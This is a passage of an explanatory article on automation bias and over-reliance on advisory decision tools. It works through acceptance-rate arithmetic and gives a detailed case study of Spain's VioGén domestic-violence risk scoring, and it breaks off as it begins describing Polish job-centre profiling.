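# Over-reliance on decision-support tools: how advisory AI systems come to determine decisions

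## What it means for advice to become the decision

A decision-support tool gives a score, a forecast or a recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. For example, a police officer receives a risk level for a woman who has reported a violent partner, or a doctor receives a list of likely diagnoses. Some of these tools are simple statistical scores that add up questionnaire answers. Others are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write their advice in ordinary sentences. Organisations introduce both kinds as support, but a recommendation becomes a de facto decision when it determines the outcome and the person merely signs it.

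Advice can become the decision because the user trusts the tool too much or has too much work to question it. The news site Axios named both causes in a report on rubber-stamping. A trusting user needs a reason to doubt the tool, while an overworked one needs more time or more colleagues. The two causes look the same from outside because in both cases the records show a long run of recommendations that nobody changed.

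The acceptance rate is the share of a tool's recommendations that its users leave unchanged. An override is a user's decision to depart from the recommendation. Over-reliance means following a tool's advice when it is wrong and the user could have found that out. Researchers often drop the last condition. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, count any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance and any rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. The condition may not matter much in a laboratory, where the experimenter can show participants all the evidence, but it matters in an office. A clerk who accepts a wrong score because another agency holds the file that would expose it has made no error of judgement. She is an under-resourced user, meaning one who lacks the time, staff, training or expert help to check the advice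 independently.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other evidence. People show it when they act on wrong advice (a commission error) or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error). *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who described people using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". By that definition, someone who weighs the machine's advice along with the other evidence and still ends up wrong has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard a machine's advice even when it is right.

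### Cockpits and control rooms

Research on automation bias began with aids for pilots and control-room operators. Through the 1990s, Mosier and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran a series of experiments with NASA's Ames Research Center. Skitka's final report on part of that work, *Automation*, describes one in which 80 students used a desktop flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map and watched a set of gauges. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not.

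Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students who monitored without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauge or map that contradicted the instruction was on the same screen. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because a glance would have exposed the error. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right often enough to outweigh the errors it introduced.

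The students also did not think the aid was infallible. They estimated its reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94% for either type of error. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both types, which suggests that they had divided the work with the aid without being told to. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested some obvious remedies. Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explicit training about the two types of error cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on missed events. These were students in a low-stakes simulation, though Skitka reports that a parallel study with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews.

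Evidence for the opposite tendency is about as old. People often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, possibly because they expect a machine to be flawless. False alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. In 2010, according to Axios, pipeline operators in Michigan repeatedly ignored critical alarms after a run of false ones, while nearly a million gallons of crude oil escaped. Courts and police forces provide examples of both tendencies. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites a London trial of live facial recognition in which officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. It also cites evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them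 instead. Since the judges departed from the advice mainly in one direction, they may have objected to release rather than to the algorithm.

### What an acceptance rate leaves open

Police officers in Spain leave about 95% of the risk scores for victims of domestic violence unchanged, but a figure like that does not prove over-reliance. An invented example shows why. Anna, Ben and Carla each handle the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases with the same tool, which is wrong in 100 of them. Each case has only two possible answers, so overriding the tool always corrects the answer when the tool is wrong and always introduces an error when it is right.

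Anna accepts everything and leaves the tool's 100 errors in place. Ben overrides the tool in 50 cases and is right in 40 of them, so he removes 40 errors, adds 10 and leaves 70. Carla also overrides it in 50 cases, but she picks them at random. The tool was wrong in about five of those, so she removes about five errors, adds about 45 and leaves about 140.

| | Acceptance rate | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors left | Wrong advice followed |
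|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Ben | 95% | 40 | 10 | 70 | 60% |
| Carla | 95% | about 5 | about 45 | about 140 | about 95% |

Ben and Carla have the same acceptance rate, but Carla leaves twice as many errors. The share of wrong advice that each follows is more informative, at 60% for Ben and 95% for Carla. An auditor who had only the acceptance rates would rate the two equally, and might well rank both above Anna, even though Anna does nothing and gets better results than Carla.

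Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) worked out the general case in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right and *a* is the acceptance rate, then when *a* is larger than *p*, the accuracy of the final decisions can range from *p* + *a* − 100% to 100% + *p* − *a*. For *p* = 90% and *a* = 95%, the range is 85% to 95%, or between 50 and 150 errors in 1,000 cases. A user who cannot tell good advice from bad has an expected accuracy of *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*), here 0.855 + 0.005 = 86%, which is Carla's result. Schoeffer and colleagues also propose an index of how well people choose their overrides, from 0 for the worst possible result at a given acceptance rate to 1 for the best. Ben scores 0.8 and Carla 0.1.

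The acceptance rate is even less informative when the tool is weaker. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tool that is right two times in three and a user who accepts two recommendations in three. Depending on which recommendations the user accepts, all of the final decisions may be right, or only a third.

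If we also know the tool's accuracy, we can use the acceptance rate to work out the minimum number of wrong recommendations a person followed. Ben and Carla each accept 950 recommendations, but only 900 of the tool's recommendations are right, so each must have followed at least 50 wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues would call any acceptance rate above the tool's accuracy over-reliance. Under the stricter definition, we also need to know whether Ben could have discovered the errors he let through. He relied too much if the evidence was in the file and he did not open it, but if no evidence existed that day, the 60 remaining errors were due to the tool's limits and he could not have prevented them.

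A low acceptance rate does not guarantee good judgement either. By the same algebra, anyone who accepts less than 80% of the advice from a tool that is right 90% of the time is certain to do worse than the tool alone, however carefully they choose. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with no professional experience in the trade to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. The reported figures imply that participants overrode about 30% of the advice, and that roughly two in three of those overrides rejected correct advice. Their accuracy was about 64%, compared with the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

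The same experiment shows how a change can improve results without improving judgement. Some participants saw only the system's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. Those who saw the separate assessments accepted right advice more often (74.7%, compared with 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, compared with 41.9%). Their accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher, a gain too small for an experiment of this size to establish. They were more willing to accept whatever the system recommended, which helped a little because the system was usually right. The same display would have lowered accuracy with a tool that was wrong more often than its users.

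### Agreement and deference

A person may accept a tool's recommendation because they agree with it, having studied the case and reached the same view, or because they defer to it, having had no view or a different one. The file contains the same entry either way. Suppose that an experienced officer and a tool, working separately, would give the same answer in 95 cases out of 100. If the officer decides every case on his own judgement, the acceptance rate will be 95% even though the tool has influenced none of his decisions.

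For this reason, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person's first decision matched the advice. When the two differ, a person who was right can keep their answer or switch to the tool's wrong one, and a person who was wrong can accept the tool's correct answer or keep their own. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance by taking only the cases in which a user's first answer differed from the AI's and counting how often the user switched to advice that was wrong. Ben's 60% may look better by this measure, since he might have made some of those 60 mistakes without the tool.

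The measurement requires someone to record a first judgement before the advice appears. Experimenters did this in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, but workplaces often do not. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may cling to a first answer once they have committed to it, so recording it can change the behaviour being measured. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) handles data without recorded first judgements by comparing the decisions of people who had AI advice with those of a control group who had none, and treats movement towards the advice as acceptance. Researchers can also measure how much people check the advice. *Check the box!*, an experiment on personnel selection, logged how long participants spent on the underlying information, how often they clicked and how many pages they opened. Another method is to plant errors in the advice and count how many of them people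 miss.

Most of this evidence comes from people with no stake in the decisions. Twenty of the 22 reviewed studies used lay participants, many recruited online for tasks outside their expertise. An experienced professional has more knowledge to draw on when a score is wrong, but may also have a heavy caseload that leaves less time to question it.

### The time to check

Suppose a caseworker has a 480-minute day, 40 cases and a tool that scores each one. To check a recommendation properly, she has to open the file, perhaps telephone someone, and work out an answer without the score. If that takes 30 minutes and she does nothing else all day, she can check 16 cases, or 40% of them, and the other 24 recommendations go through unexamined. If she has 80 cases, she can still check only 16, or 20%, and 64 recommendations go through unexamined. She trusts the tool as much as before and works as hard,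 but the recommendation has become the decision in 80% of her cases, up from 60%.

Suppose the tool is wrong in one case out of ten, as it was for Anna, Ben and Carla, and the caseworker checks cases at random, catching every error in the ones she checks. With 40 cases a day, she catches 40% of the wrong advice and follows the other 60%. With 80 cases, she follows 80% of it. The errors that get past her rise from 2.4 to 6.4 a day. Because she overrides only the errors she finds, her acceptance rate rises only from 96% to 98%, and a manager monitoring that rate would notice almost nothing.

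Wider use can therefore raise dependence without any change in attitude. An organisation that buys a tool to handle more cases, or the same cases with fewer people, moves its staff from the 40-case day towards the 80-case day. Skill loss, a decline in how well people do a task unaided after working with a tool, would also raise dependence. If lack of practice lengthened each check to 40 minutes, each person could do only 12 a day, or 15% of 80 cases.

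She can choose which cases to check, and if the doubtful ones are recognisable, 16 well-chosen checks will catch far more errors than 16 random ones. She can also check every case by spending less time on each, 12 minutes if there are 40 cases or six if there are 80. Whether six minutes is enough to find anything depends on the work, and a hurried second opinion can be worse than none. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives an example in which an aid is right 70% of the time and its user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. She considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it. When she rejects it, she has to solve the problem in whatever time remains, and her accuracy drops to 40%. Her overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, which is lower than if she had always followed the aid or always worked alone.

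Pressure may also change how people treat advice, not just how much of it they can check. Ryan Kennedy, who studies trust and automation at the University of Houston, told Axios that people with little time and little information "tend to just trust whatever the algorithm gives them". According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a tool's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. A review cited in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* found automation bias particularly strong under time pressure, in ambiguous cases and where the interface encouraged acceptance by default. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found both omission and commission errors in a simulated prescribing task. However, neither harder tasks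 nor interruptions made automation bias worse. The psychological effect of workload is therefore uncertain, but workload still limits how many checks a person can make in a day.

Time is only one of the things a reviewer needs. Meaningful human review is review by someone with the authority, time, information and competence to reach a different result, and a person who lacks any one of these may sign every decision without having made it. To find out whether advice has become the decision in a particular police station, clinic or office, one has to ask:

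- What does the tool advise, and is it a statistical score or a language model?
- Who uses it, and how much time do they have for each case?
- How often do they follow it and, where anyone has measured this, how often do they follow it when it is wrong?
- What happens when it is wrong, and who is in a position to notice?
- How did dependence on it change as its use spread?

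## Spain: police risk scores for victims of domestic violence

When a woman in Spain reports a violent partner, a police officer enters her answers to a questionnaire into a web application called VioGén. The application returns a risk level, which largely determines how much police protection she gets. The Interior Ministry built VioGén after a 2004 law on violence against women and has run it since July 2007. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. Its score is a weighted sum of the questionnaire answers, and it uses no language model. In a poster on the system, Martinez, Garcia and colleagues classify its two formulas as actuarial tools made with classical statistics rather than artificial intelligence.

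### From the interview to the level of protection

The form has 35 questions, including whether the man used a weapon, whether his aggression or threats have escalated in the last six months, and whether the woman has told him that she wants to leave. According to a *New York Times* investigation that The Star republished in 2024, officers fill in the form after interviewing the woman, speaking to witnesses and looking at documents and other agencies' records. The process takes at least a couple of hours, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020).

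Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2021), in *A Twist in Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Tools*, explain how the answers become a level. The developers took 6,613 cases from 2015 and looked at which women had reported new violence within six months. They then gave each risk factor a weight equal to its odds ratio. Suppose that 20 out of 100 women whose partner showed a certain behaviour suffered another attack, compared with 10 out of 100 women whose partner did not. The odds are 20 to 80 in the first group and 10 to 90 in the second, so the odds ratio is 0.25 / 0.111 = 2.25. If *a* is 1 for a risk factor that is present and 0 for one that is absent, and *w* is its weight, then

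score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Each risk level has a threshold, and VioGén recommends the highest level whose threshold the score reaches. The weights come from data, but the developers set the thresholds by their own judgement. Juan José López Ossorio, the ministry psychologist who helped create the system, declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula.

Until 2025 there were five levels: negligible (*no apreciado*), low, medium, high and extreme. The officer sees the recommended level and then assigns one. At the extreme level, police guard the woman around the clock. At the higher levels, they patrol near her home, track the man's movements and can offer her a shelter, while women at the lower levels mainly get follow-up calls. A January 2025 instruction from the ministry's security department (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025) sets compulsory protection measures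 for each level, so an officer who accepts the recommended level also accepts the minimum protection that goes with it.

Police repeat the assessment at fixed intervals and whenever the woman reports something new. They use a second form, which has its own formula and records what has changed. The intervals below come from Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues. The case numbers are ministry data reported by Baena (2026) in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*.

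| Risk level | Next review within | Active cases, 31 August 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 72 hours | 21 | 0.02% |
| High | 7 days | 1,157 | 1.1% |
| Medium | 30 days | 16,355 | 15.3% |
| Low | 60 days | 89,016 | 83.5% |
| Negligible (abolished in 2025) | 60 days, only with a protection order | – | – |

Since March 2019, VioGén has run a second calculation on the first form to estimate the risk of a lethal attack. A high result can raise the risk level automatically and flag the case to prosecutors and judges as one "of special relevance".

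### Where the 95% comes from

Officers leave about 95% of the scores unchanged, according to AlgorithmWatch, Eticas (an auditing organisation) and officials who spoke to the *New York Times* in 2024. These are probably not three separate measurements. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) takes the figure from a 2014 work by Jorge Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch attributes it to a study from the same year. Zurita Bayona had links to the system's developers, since González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas list him among the collaborators on their book about it, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*.

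The officials may have had newer data, but the article gives no date or case count for their figure. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (January 2025), another republished *New York Times* report, presents the 95% as a finding by the *Times*, although the original investigation had attributed it to officials.

The traceable figure is therefore at least twelve years old and describes an earlier version of the tool. The developers calculated the weights from cases in 2015, after Zurita Bayona's study appeared, and changed the form again in 2019. The automatic increase for lethal risk may now cover some cases in which officers used to raise the level themselves, which would push up the acceptance rate even if officers were just as careful. But officers may also override the tool more often now that its failures are well known. No newer measurement appears to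 be public. The monthly figures that Baena reports give the number of cases at each risk level, but not how many of those levels an officer changed.

Eticas concludes from the 95% that officers are delegating their judgement to the system. But it restates 95% of scores as "95% of police officers", which is a different claim. Every officer might change one score in twenty, or one officer in twenty might change every score while the rest change none. The second pattern would be much more worrying, and a single national rate cannot distinguish them. As with Ben and Carla, the rate also doesn't show whether officers changed the right scores. The 5% that officers changed is also a large number of decisions, about 450,000 if the rate held for all of the nearly nine million assessments made since 2007.

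### Raising a score and lowering it

Martinez and colleagues write that an officer may raise the risk level but not reduce it. AlgorithmWatch mentions only increases, as does Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. The *New York Times* reports that police learn to overrule the recommendation when the evidence justifies it, but does not specify whether they raise or lower the level. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues say only that the officer decides on the level.

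One court case does not fit the rule. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a ruling of 30 September 2020 in which Spain's National Court, the Audiencia Nacional, held the Interior Ministry liable for the Civil Guard's poor protection of a woman. In her account, the algorithm rated the risk as low, and the officers recorded it one level lower, as "not appreciated", without making further inquiries. The date and facts match the case of Stefany González Escarraman, a 26-year-old from near Seville whose husband killed her in 2016. According to the *New York Times* investigation, however, VioGén itself rated her risk as negligible. Either officers could still lower a score in 2016, or one of the two accounts confuses the recommended level with the assigned one.

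Under the forms introduced in 2019, officers could probably raise the risk level but not lower it. The rule before then is uncertain, and it is unclear from these accounts whether the 2025 protocol keeps the restriction.

Because officers can raise a risk score but not lower it, any acceptance rate includes some compulsory acceptances. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it unchanged, which counts as acceptance. A score already at the extreme level cannot be raised, so it always counts as accepted. The rule protects women from officers who wrongly dismiss the danger, but it doesn't help when a score is too low and the officer fails to notice.

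### Caseloads and missing information

In some places one officer works with more than 100 victims, according to the police union quoted in the *New York Times* investigation. Madrid's regional government gave a similar figure in October 2026, an average of one protecting officer per 100 women. An officer with 100 women spread across the levels as in the table, who did all their reviews at the intervals shown, would do about three reviews every working day, in addition to making the calls, arranging the patrols and dealing with new complaints. In Seville province about 20 new cases arrive each day, said Francisco Javier Curto, the commander responsible for them. He called VioGén "effective but not perfect" and said that his teams could not possibly protect every victim.

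Specialists are also scarce. AlgorithmWatch reports that in 2017 the Civil Guard had 654 officers in its teams for women and children, fewer than one per station. The 2004 law envisaged teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors who would also examine the aggressor. Several such teams existed before the spending cuts that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

Use of VioGén has grown much faster than its number of users. About 30,000 police officers and other agents had access in 2018, and the ministry counted 31,352 police users in January 2025. Over roughly the same period, active cases rose from 55,000 to more than 100,000. Cases per user have clearly risen, although the average means little because many users probably handle few cases. Police had carried out 7.115 million assessments by January 2025, an average of about 400,000 a year, and the annual number since then has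 been more than twice that. According to Eticas, the legal scholar Lucana Estévez Mendoza suggests that officers question the score less as their workload rises. That is plausible, but confirming it would require repeated measurements of the override rate.

Eticas also claims that VioGén gives out only as many extreme scores as the police can afford. Eticas had no access to the formula or the data, and fixed thresholds like those Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues describe would not change with the budget. The people who chose the thresholds may still have considered staffing, since the tool was meant to direct limited resources to the women most at risk.

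A shortage of time affects the score before anyone decides whether to accept it, because a risk factor that nobody mentions counts the same as one that is absent. In an invented example, three factors with weights of 2, 2 and 3 are present, and medium risk starts at 6. The full score is 7, which is medium. If the woman leaves out the third factor, the score is 4, which is below medium. A woman called Luz told the *New York Times* that police repeatedly rated her low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything, and she knew some of the officers personally. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection.

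More than 80% of the women Eticas interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire, and only 35% said police had told them their score. Eticas worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors, so these women may not be typical of everyone who goes through the system. A woman who does not know her score cannot object to it, even though she is one of the few people who could notice a mistake.

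In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid. Neighbours heard her screams, and staff at her children's school later said that they had seen signs of trouble. Police interviewed neither the neighbours nor the school, according to the *New York Times* investigation, and a police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the officers accepted the rating. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. If better answers on the VioGén form would have changed the risk level, this was over-reliance in the strict sense. Outsiders cannot tell whether they would have, or which answers were wrong, because the police have not released the completed form.

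In Escarraman's case, the important information may already have been in the interview. She told police that her husband had punched and choked her. López Ossorio has since called attempted strangulation the main indicator of lethal violence where there has already been physical violence. El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026), which reports his comment, lists it among the indicators that the ministry still planned to add. An officer who knew its significance could have raised the risk level by hand. Overrides exist for cases like this, where the officer has relevant information that the formula leaves out, but recognizing such a case requires specialist knowledge that many of the officers filling in the form do not have.

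The tool can also make up for a lack of experience. Before VioGén, an investigation depended on "the experience of the policeman", according to Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised the project. Without the form, he says, a young officer who sees a victim late at night might miss the danger. Ángeles Carmona, who headed the judiciary's observatory on domestic violence, told AlgorithmWatch about a man in Seville whom VioGén had rated as likely to attack again and who had to wear a tracking wristband. When police saw its signal moving quickly towards the woman's home, they broke in and stopped him from suffocating her with a pillow.

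### From the police station to the court

Police send the form and the score to the prosecutors and judges who handle the woman's case, and judges can use the score when deciding on protection orders or on holding the man in custody. This in principle gives her a second human review, but the judge may rely on the same score as the officer.

The day after her police interview, Escarraman went to court with a swollen black eye and asked for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing VioGén's risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death in front of their children. In 2020 her family won its case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and to protect her. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, writes that the National Court ordered compensation for a miscalculation. If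 del Pozo Pérez is right about the officers, the mistake was at least partly theirs, and the judge relied on a risk level they had lowered.

In 2018 a judge refused Itziar P.'s request to stop her husband from seeing their two daughters, partly because VioGén had rated her risk as low. That score estimated the risk that he would attack her again and did not assess the danger to the children. Itziar P., a psychologist in Castellón, had recorded her husband threatening that they would all end up dead. Seven months after the judge's refusal, her husband killed both girls while they were staying with him. According to her lawyer, the ministry adapted the forms to cover the danger to children only after this case. The ministry began assessing that danger in March 2019.

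A judge granted Hemid a restraining order a few days after the January attack, despite her low risk score. Her husband largely ignored the order and moved into a flat less than 500 metres away. Her brother-in-law, Jesús Melguizo, said that he asked her court-appointed lawyer for help and that the lawyer replied that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". By Melguizo's account, the lawyer used the score to predict what the police would do, and apparently concluded that there was no point in asking them. An acceptance rate would not record this effect, because the lawyer had no power to accept or override the score.

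Each of these people knew less than the officer about how the score was produced. A judge can read the ticked boxes without learning that the woman was exhausted or that nobody spoke to the neighbours. The label also doesn't show how large the risk is. According to the ministry, about one in seven women rated low risk (14%) have reported further harm, and a judge who read that figure might decide differently from one who read "low". The *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), from the ministry's Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, warns on its cover that an assessment is a probabilistic estimate for a particular time and context, meant to help a professional decide.

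### Testing the homicide figures

Between 2007 and the middle of 2024, current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain. Police had assessed 247 of them with VioGén. The ministry would not disclose their scores, so the *New York Times* used reports from a judicial agency, published almost every year from 2010 to 2022, which gave the scores of 98 women. Of these, 55 had a negligible or low score.

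That is 56%, but many of the victims would be expected to have low scores because most women in the system do. In 2024, 83% of the 92,000 active cases were in the two lowest classes. If the score had no connection with homicide, about 81 of the 98 women would have been in those classes and 17 above them. The actual numbers were 55 and 43. On these figures, a woman at medium risk or above was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman below it. The difference is far too large to be chance in a sample of 98.

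However, the homicide reports end in 2022, while the 83% is a snapshot from 2024. High-risk cases almost doubled when the ministry changed the form in 2019, so in earlier years the upper classes were probably smaller and the true difference in risk larger. The snapshot also leaves out closed cases. Police can close a case only when its level is below medium, which suggests that the lowest classes made up more than 83% of all the women scored. If patrols and surveillance saved some of the women with high scores, those women are also missing from the homicide figures, and the tool looks worse than it was.

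Other differences could make VioGén look better than it is. The snapshot records women's levels after months of reviews, while the reports may give an earlier and higher level for some victims. The 98 women are also fewer than half of the 247 and may not be representative. The evidence suggests that VioGén separates higher from lower risks of homicide, but "four times" is only a rough estimate.

The ministry objects that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner from the one police had assessed. The second objection is a good one, since a score for one man doesn't measure the risk from another. The first is weaker because police repeat the assessment to keep the risk level up to date. The ministry could settle much of this by publishing each victim's last score, its date and whether it concerned the man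 who killed her.

It also argues that homicide is too rare to predict well. By its count, 0.03% of the 814,000 women reported as victims since 2007 were later killed, or about 30 in 100,000. If those 30 deaths followed the same pattern as the 98, about 13 would be among the 17,000 women rated medium risk or above (one in 1,300) and 17 among the 83,000 rated lower (one in 4,900). The lower group would have more deaths, even though each woman in it is at less risk, because it is so much larger. An officer who doubts a low score has no easy way to tell which of thousands of similar cases will end in homicide.

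Some victims' groups draw a different conclusion from the same deaths. Carme Vidal Estruel of Tamaia, an association in Barcelona, argues that low risk should not be an option. She says that reporting a partner is a moment of maximum danger because he realises that he is losing control. If she is right, the score may rank women correctly and still leave those at the lowest level with too little protection. A more accurate formula would not settle how much protection the police should provide at each level.

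### Repeat attacks

Pueyo thinks VioGén should be judged on whether it predicts new assaults, which are much more common than killings. López Ossorio's team tested this in 2017 and found an area under the curve, a standard measure of prediction, between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who was attacked again had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who was not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. At the lower end of the range, VioGén ranks the two women correctly about two times in three.

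In the ministry's figures, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. The rate is higher in the higher-risk group, as it should be, but the figures leave out women who are afraid to report a second time. Eticas notes that most studies of VioGén come from people who helped to develop it, and the ministry has refused outside auditors access to the algorithm.

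Better use of the available information could correct some of the system's errors, which officers repeat when they accept its recommendations. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues, who include a ministry researcher, studied 46,047 cases that police registered between October 2016 and December 2017, following each for two years. They trained a machine-learning model for the repeat assessments, using the history of each case and details such as the couple's ages and where they lived. The model would have corrected more than 25% of the cases in which the existing system had recommended too little protection, and was more accurate overall.

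The ministry says repeat attacks have fallen from 40% to about 15% of all gender violence cases since 2007, and it calls VioGén's contribution to reducing violence an "incontestable fact". A fall of that size is important if the two percentages measure the same thing. But it doesn't show how much the score helped, because VioGén also introduced standard protection measures, regular follow-up and records that police could share across regions. Any of these might have helped even with a cruder way of ranking cases. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who in 2020 called VioGén "among the best things available", told the *New York Times* four years later that its effectiveness remained unclear.

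### VioGén 2 and the next protocol

The government announced VioGén 2 in January 2025, and the new protocol took effect on 30 June. It abolished the negligible level, requires officers to enter more information and provides for personalised security plans. The share of women at the bottom of the scale has barely changed. About 85% of active cases were in the two lowest classes in November 2024, and 83.5% were at low risk, now the lowest level, in August 2026. The change may still matter to individual women, because under the earlier rules police reviewed a low-risk case within 60 days but a negligible one only if there was a protection order.

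The lethality calculation now accounts for many of the higher risk ratings. Baena reports 14,046 cases of special relevance in August 2026, 17.2% more than a year earlier. All of them were at medium risk or above, and they made up about 80% of the active cases at those levels.

By January 2026 police had made more than eight million assessments, and more than 100,000 cases were active. Between 25% and 30% of new cases now enter the system through Protocol Zero, in which police open a case without a complaint from the victim. This allows the system to cover victims who don't file a complaint, which no change to the formula can do. According to RTVE's *Mejoras en el sistema Viogén y más formación en violencia de género* (2026), only 22% of the women killed by partners or former partners had filed a complaint.

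On 9 October 2026 Madrid's regional government asked the national government for an urgent review of VioGén. Its reasons, according to Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid* (2026), were that four of the eight women killed in the region by partners or former partners in 2025 were in the system, all rated low risk, and that only 132 of the region's 12,851 active cases were rated high or extreme risk. "The algorithms of the system do not work," said Miguel Ángel García Martín, the regional minister who made the request.

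Four deaths are too few to support that conclusion. About 83.5% of active cases nationally are classed as low risk, so a score unrelated to homicide would put all four women in that class almost half the time (0.835⁴ ≈ 0.49), and a useful score could easily do so too. Europa Press' *La Comunidad reivindica lucha contra violencia de género frente a "izquierda hipócrita"* (2026) reports that the other four women were not in the system. The additional specialist police García Martín requested would help whether or not he is right about the algorithm.

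In May 2026 a team at the Miguel Hernández University in Elche was recalibrating the score for the ministry and testing whether artificial intelligence would improve it, according to El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas*. The team's director, Fernando Miró, said the ministry had set one "red line", that an algorithm may not decide by itself. An officer's signature satisfies that condition, however little the officer has checked. Eticas has recommended that officers add a written justification to the score, and the Spanish researcher Ujué Agudo would have them record their own decision before they see the score. Either step would make it easier to tell whether an officer agreed with the score or simply deferred to it.

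On 1 December 2026 the acting interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, announced that the system would soon include a new risk assessment covering attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy, economic control, digital harassment, threats to children and cruelty to pets. Ministry sources told RTVE that this "new predictive model" was still in development (*Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"*, 2026). Two days later, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reported that the ministry was preparing the new police protocol after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings, and that the next government would have to put it into operation.

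## Job-centre profiling in Poland and immigration enforcement in Britain

From 2014 to 2019, every job centre in Poland used a simple points system, without machine learning, to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The counsellor who interviewed the person had the final say. Counsellors left more than 99% of the tool's recommendations unchanged, although many job centres considered it useless. By comparison, Spanish police officers leave about 95% of VioGén's scores unchanged.

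### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the country's job centres, in almost 350 towns and cities, could not help everyone who registered. Before 2014, counsellors chose whom to help from broad groups defined in law, such as young people and the long-term unemployed. Critics said this left too much to individual counsellors, and that people with better skills got more than their share of help. The labour ministry presented the new tool as a way to make the choice uniform across the country.

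The tool used 24 questions, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* Registration records supplied the answers to eight, such as the person's age, sex, education, disability and length of unemployment. The counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview. They sounded open-ended, but she had to record each reply by choosing from a fixed list on her screen. For example, a person explained in his own words what made it hard to find work, and the counsellor picked from 22 possible reasons. The ministry advised counsellors to keep the lists hidden so that people could not tailor their answers.

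Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant lower "employability". People who had registered mainly to get job offers or training received no points for that answer, while those who wanted unemployment benefit received 2, health insurance 4 and a pre-retirement benefit 8. Women received one point for their sex. The software added up the points, to a maximum of 155, and recommended a profile. The shares in the table come from *Profiling the unemployed* by Jędrzej Niklas, a legal scholar who studied the system for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation.

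| Profile | Points | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | up to 22 | 2% | Mainly job placement; training or a start-up subsidy if the job centre could justify it |
| II | over 22 | 65% | The full range, including training, apprenticeships, subsidised jobs and start-up subsidies |
| III | over 59 | 33% | Outsourced services and optional programmes, which few job centres offered |

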